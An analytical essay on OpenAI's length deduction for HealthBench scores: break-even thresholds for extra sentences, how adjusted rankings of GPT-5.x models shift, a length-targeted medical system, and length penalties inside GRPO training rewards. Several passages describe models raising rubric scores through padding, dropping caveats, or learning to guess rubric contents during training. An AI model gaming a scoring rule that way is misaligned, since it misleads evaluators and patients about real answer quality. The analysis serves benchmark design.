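Under the HealthBench deduction, a 21st sentence with probability q of meeting a new criterion changes the expected score by 10q − 0.6, so it breaks even at q = 6%. Scoring on coverage alone would reward the first section's example of ten extra sentences with a 5% chance each. With the deduction, each of those sentences gains 0.5 points on average and loses 0.6, so the model does slightly better by leaving them out.

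Meeting a criterion worth 10 points offsets the length penalty on about 1,670 characters, so a model can write most of a page to meet it and still raise its score. This leaves room for explanations, which dividing by length tends to discourage.

The threshold also remains constant as the answer changes. If five of the 20 sentences meet one criterion each, deleting the other 15 raises the score from 50 to 59. Deleting one of the remaining five would reduce the length penalty by 0.6 points but lose the 10 points for its criterion.

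However, each criterion is worth less when a rubric has more of them, while the penalty for a sentence stays the same. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training average 26 criteria. If these are equally weighted, each is worth 3.8 points, and a sentence needs a 16% chance of meeting one to break even. HealthBench rubrics are closer to the running example. The questions that Agnoli and colleagues graded had about eight positive criteria each, which would put the break-even probability near 5%.

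When a rubric also has negative criteria, the length deduction reduces how much risk of a penalty is acceptable when adding a sentence. For a sentence with a 20% chance of earning 5 rubric points, the risk of an 8-point penalty must be below about 8.8%, down from 12.5% without the deduction.

The deduction for five 100-character sentences is 2.99 points because 500 extra characters raised scores by roughly that much in OpenAI's tests. In a rubric like the example's, this corresponds to the 6% threshold, meaning a 6% chance that each sentence meets a new criterion. The deduction therefore cancels the gain from increasing a typical model's verbosity, and extra text raises a model's score only if it adds more points than that.

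Canceling that whole gain requires a strong assumption, that none of it reflected real improvement. Some of the criteria met by the longer answers presumably described things that patients needed to know, and the fitted line doesn't separate these from criteria met by chance. If half of the average gain reflected real improvement, a deduction of about 1.5 points per 500 characters would be fairer than 2.99. Choosing between the two deductions would require asking readers whether the longer answers were better.

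### How the order of models changed

The deduction changes some comparisons completely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, repeats the results for earlier models and adds three new ones. Sol is the flagship of the three and Terra a cheaper version:

| Model | HealthBench: characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional: characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
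| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 |

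Among the five models in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score and the lowest length-adjusted one. Its answers average 4,222 characters, so the adjustment subtracts 13.3 points. The other four models stay in the same order relative to each other. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the five models.

Adjusting for length improves GPT-5.6 Sol's standing against GPT-5.5. Its raw HealthBench score is 2.8 points lower, but its answers are about 550 characters shorter, and after the adjustment it leads by half a point. OpenAI treats that half-point lead as no real difference, which seems right.

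Some of these reversals depend more than others on the exact size of the deduction. GPT-5 overtakes GPT-5.1 on HealthBench with any deduction above 0.42 points per 500 characters, which is well below OpenAI's. GPT-5.1 falls behind GPT-5.4 only at 2.2 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol passes GPT-5.5 only at 2.55. A deduction just 15% smaller than OpenAI's would eliminate Sol's small lead.

GPT-5.1 also gives reason to doubt that scores rise linearly with length. Its answers are 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's, which should add 7.9 points according to the linear fit, but the raw scores differ by only 1.1. GPT-5.1 may be a weaker model that raised its score by writing more. Or extra text may add fewer points once an answer is long and few criteria are left to meet, in which case a constant deduction takes too much from the longest answers. The published averages fit both explanations, and distinguishing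 them would require scores for GPT-5.1 at several verbosity settings.

The adjusted scores don't show steady progress either. GPT-5 still has the highest adjusted scores on HealthBench (57.7) and HealthBench Hard (34.7). OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where score differences between strong models are a poor measure of quality, and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. It reports that gains on the newer benchmark predicted gains on its other internal tests much better. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5 by 13.1 points before the length adjustment and 14.3 after it, so the adjustment accounts for only 1.2 points of the lead.

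When answers are shorter than 2,000 characters, part of an improvement in the length-adjusted score can come from brevity alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares a new version of Sol for ChatGPT with the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant. On HealthBench, the adjusted score rose by 3.6 points and the raw score by only 1.2, so two thirds of the adjusted gain came from shortening the average answer from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. On HealthBench Hard, where the new model's answers averaged 1,450 characters, the adjustment raised its score from 27.1 to 31.4. None of its 15.6-point gain on HealthBench Professional came from brevity, because its answers there were slightly longer than its predecessor's.

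The date matters when quoting more recent figures. OpenAI first published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and, according to the change log, revised the model's HealthBench values on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

### Checking the deduction against a trained model

The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues is a rough test of whether the adjustment moves scores in the right direction. During training, their model's HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points, but its answers grew by about 1,400 characters. With OpenAI's deduction, the gain shrinks to 1.4 points.

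Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model somewhat more often. The adjusted scores still put the trained model slightly ahead, but they are much closer to the judges' preference than the raw scores are. This supports the deduction only mildly, because the researchers used a different grader and a far smaller model than the ones OpenAI tested.

But the deduction doesn't address the drop in factual correctness, because a model that made the same mistakes in 2,000 characters would lose nothing.

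### The bonus for short answers

The formula adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters at the same rate as it subtracts them from longer ones. An empty answer would gain 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard. In the running example, which has no negative criteria, its total score would be 12.

On the real benchmark, penalties for omissions probably cancel this bonus. Based on the earlier estimate of the points that penalize omissions, an empty answer loses roughly 12 to 17 points before the length adjustment and ends up at zero or slightly below. This depends on the rubric, so on a prompt without such penalties, the bonus could still make an empty answer score higher than a long, mostly useless one.

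The more realistic danger is that a model drops caveats. In the earlier example, the exceptions to advice about ibuprofen took about 45 characters. With the length penalty, deleting them gains 0.27 points on HealthBench, so they are worth keeping if they have at least a 2.7% chance of meeting a criterion worth 10 points. A model without access to the rubric will keep the common warnings, which are likely to be in it, but the penalty creates a small, consistent incentive to leave out the rest.

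HealthBench Consensus scores answers on criteria that physicians agreed on. Before the length adjustment, GPT-5 scored 96.0 with answers averaging 2,880 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3 with answers averaging 1,740. The much shorter answers met the criteria nearly as often.

On HealthBench Hard, by contrast, the raw score fell from 41.6 to 31.1 between the same two models, while the adjusted score fell only from 34.7 to 33.1. GPT-5.6 Sol earned fewer of the points that physicians had assigned, but the adjustment for its shorter answers offset most of the loss. Some of the missing content may have been dispensable, and some may have been advice that a patient in an unusual situation needed. Neither score separates the two. A breakdown of which criteria the shorter answers stopped meeting would be more useful to a clinician than a more precise adjusted score.

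OpenAI notes that its prompts don't tell the models about the deduction, so a model can't shorten its answer because it has read the scoring rule. A developer can still choose a verbosity setting that suits the rule or train the model to give shorter answers. If extra text adds fewer points as an answer grows, the HealthBench score is highest at the length where the next 500 characters would add 2.99 points before the deduction.

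### A system with a length target

MDIA, a medical system by Cruz and Rey-Blanco, has length limits built into its design. One model collects evidence with 14 medical tools, such as searches of research papers and drug databases. Another sends the case to a specialist in digestive, eye or nervous-system medicine, or to a generalist. A separate step then writes the final answer, typically in 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never more than 4,000. A last check looks for safety and formatting problems. The models are versions of Google's Gemini without further training.

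The target range starts at 2,000 characters, where OpenAI's adjustment is zero. An answer within the range loses at most 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional, and an answer at the cap loses 5.9. The formula keeps adding points below 2,000 characters, so a designer who wanted only the highest score would keep cutting as long as 100 characters of text added less than 0.29 points before the adjustment.

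Cruz and Rey-Blanco list "length-aware synthesis" among the changes that raised the system's performance. Version 1.0.53, which introduced it, scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader. They compare this with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary model and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's best published system at the time.

The comparison may mix raw and length-adjusted scores. GPT-5.4's 48.1 is length-adjusted, and its raw score is 51.9. The formula that Cruz and Rey-Blanco print for the benchmark has no length term. If they used it to score their own system, MDIA, its lead over GPT-5.4 on raw scores is 10.8 points, not 14.6. The 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians is probably length-adjusted too. With an average answer of 2,500 characters, MDIA would lose about 1.5 points to the adjustment, and its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians would fall from 3.7 points to 2.2. Cruz and Rey-Blanco already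 call the 3.7-point lead directional because their margin of sampling error is about 2.3 points.

Their results also suggest that the shorter answers earned fewer raw points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, version 1.0.50 scored 67.7. The corresponding score in their summary, apparently for the version with the length target, is 65.9. A drop of this size could easily be chance, but it matches the fitted line's prediction for answers about 600 characters shorter.

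Other choices in an evaluation can matter as much as length. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends at least one follow-up message. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose by 5.0 points under one grader and 6.3 under another. On HealthBench Professional, a length deduction of 6.3 points corresponds to more than 2,100 characters. Adjusted scores are therefore comparable only if the rest of the procedure is the same.

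### One price for every question and language

Using 2,000 characters as the reference for every question doesn't affect comparisons between models, though it may seem unfair because some questions need one line and others need several pages. Changing the reference to 1,000 characters would lower every model's HealthBench score by 5.98 points and leave the gaps between models unchanged. The reference affects only how readers might interpret a score. An adjusted 57 doesn't mean that a model earned 57% of the available points.

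The fixed deduction per character can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a full answer about a complicated treatment plan needs 6,000 characters and meets all ten criteria, while a 2,000-character answer meets eight. The full answer scores 76.1 after a 23.9-point deduction, and the shorter one scores 80. The two missing items could easily be worth the extra reading to a patient who must follow the plan. When someone has a quick question about hay fever, however, the same deduction per character may be too small to discourage three unnecessary paragraphs.

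OpenAI sets a separate length penalty for each benchmark, and the penalty for HealthBench Professional is half that for HealthBench. This accounts for clinicians' requests as a group but not for differences among their individual questions.

Character counts also measure content unevenly across languages. A Japanese or Chinese translation usually needs far fewer characters than the English original. If the example answer took 800 characters in Japanese, it would gain 7.2 points for the same information. When all models answer in the same language, each gets a similar bonus, so their ranking is unlikely to change much. But padding is penalized less. A 40-character Japanese sentence loses 0.24 points and breaks even at a 2.4% chance of success, compared with 6% for its English equivalent.

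Links can have the opposite effect. If the count includes web addresses, a citation with a 100-character address adds as much to the penalty as a sentence, even though the reader may well want the source and may never look at the address. A developer could avoid both problems by counting the words a reader sees, or by fitting a separate line for each language.

### An earlier approach

Developers corrected preference scores for length before they corrected rubric scores. AlpacaEval reports a system's win rate, which is the share of instructions on which a language model judge prefers the system's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. These judges tend to favor the longer answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Dubois and colleagues (2024), fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the system being tested, the instruction, and the difference in the answers' lengths. It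 then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero.

OpenAI's HealthBench adjustment also estimates the effect of length and removes it. But AlpacaEval compares each answer with another answer to the same instruction, so an instruction that calls for an essay has a longer reference than one that calls for a name. AlpacaEval's length effect also levels off for very large differences in length, whereas the HealthBench deduction keeps growing at the same rate.

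Both methods can remove credit for quality when they correct for length. Longer answers are often better because a system with more knowledge has more to write, and a regression can attribute some of the value of that knowledge to length. OpenAI's verbosity settings reduce this problem by varying length within the same model, which keeps its knowledge roughly constant. They don't eliminate it, because a more verbose answer can still be better.

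### Length penalties inside a training reward

A developer could use the adjusted score as a reward in training. The reference of 2,000 characters would then have no effect, because a constant added to every answer's score cancels out in GRPO. The penalty per character would still apply, so the model would learn to add a sentence only if it has at least a 6% chance of success, however long the answer already is.

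The length deduction can have far too much influence when the rubric gives every answer the same score. Suppose all 16 answers in a group meet the same criteria and their lengths are spread evenly between 1,800 and 2,200 characters. Their rewards then differ only by the deduction. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, the shortest answer ends up 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and would even if the deduction were a hundred times smaller. On prompts where the model fails every criterion, it learns only to write shorter answers. Calculating the spread before applying the deduction, or skipping groups with equal rubric scores, would avoid this.

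Training can also make a fixed length penalty out of date. OpenAI's slope describes models at the time of the test. If a model learns to guess the contents of rubrics, its extra sentences might have a 10% chance of success instead of 6%. In the running example, each would then earn one point on average and lose 0.6 to the penalty, so answers would start to get longer again. The developer would have to keep measuring the effect of length during training and raise the penalty.

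Penalties already in use tend to work differently. The deduction in the video-caption reward of Gao and colleagues starts only when a caption makes far more claims than its reference, and it has a maximum. Adding a claim therefore doesn't increase the deduction below the threshold or once the maximum is reached. The threshold adapts to each prompt, unlike a fixed number of characters, but it requires a reference for every prompt and works poorly if the reference is too long or too short.

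A developer can also reduce the incentive to write longer answers by having the grader give one overall mark instead of adding up points for separate criteria. A further detail may then leave the mark unchanged, and visible padding may lower it.

In the experiments by Ryu and colleagues, the model trained on an overall preference scored 8.2 points lower on coverage than the one trained on summed criteria, but its answers were less than half as long. A deduction of 0.73 points per 500 characters, a quarter of the HealthBench rate, would be enough to rank it first, as the judges did. Training on the overall preference achieved this without a length deduction, so it didn't penalize a long answer when the question required one.
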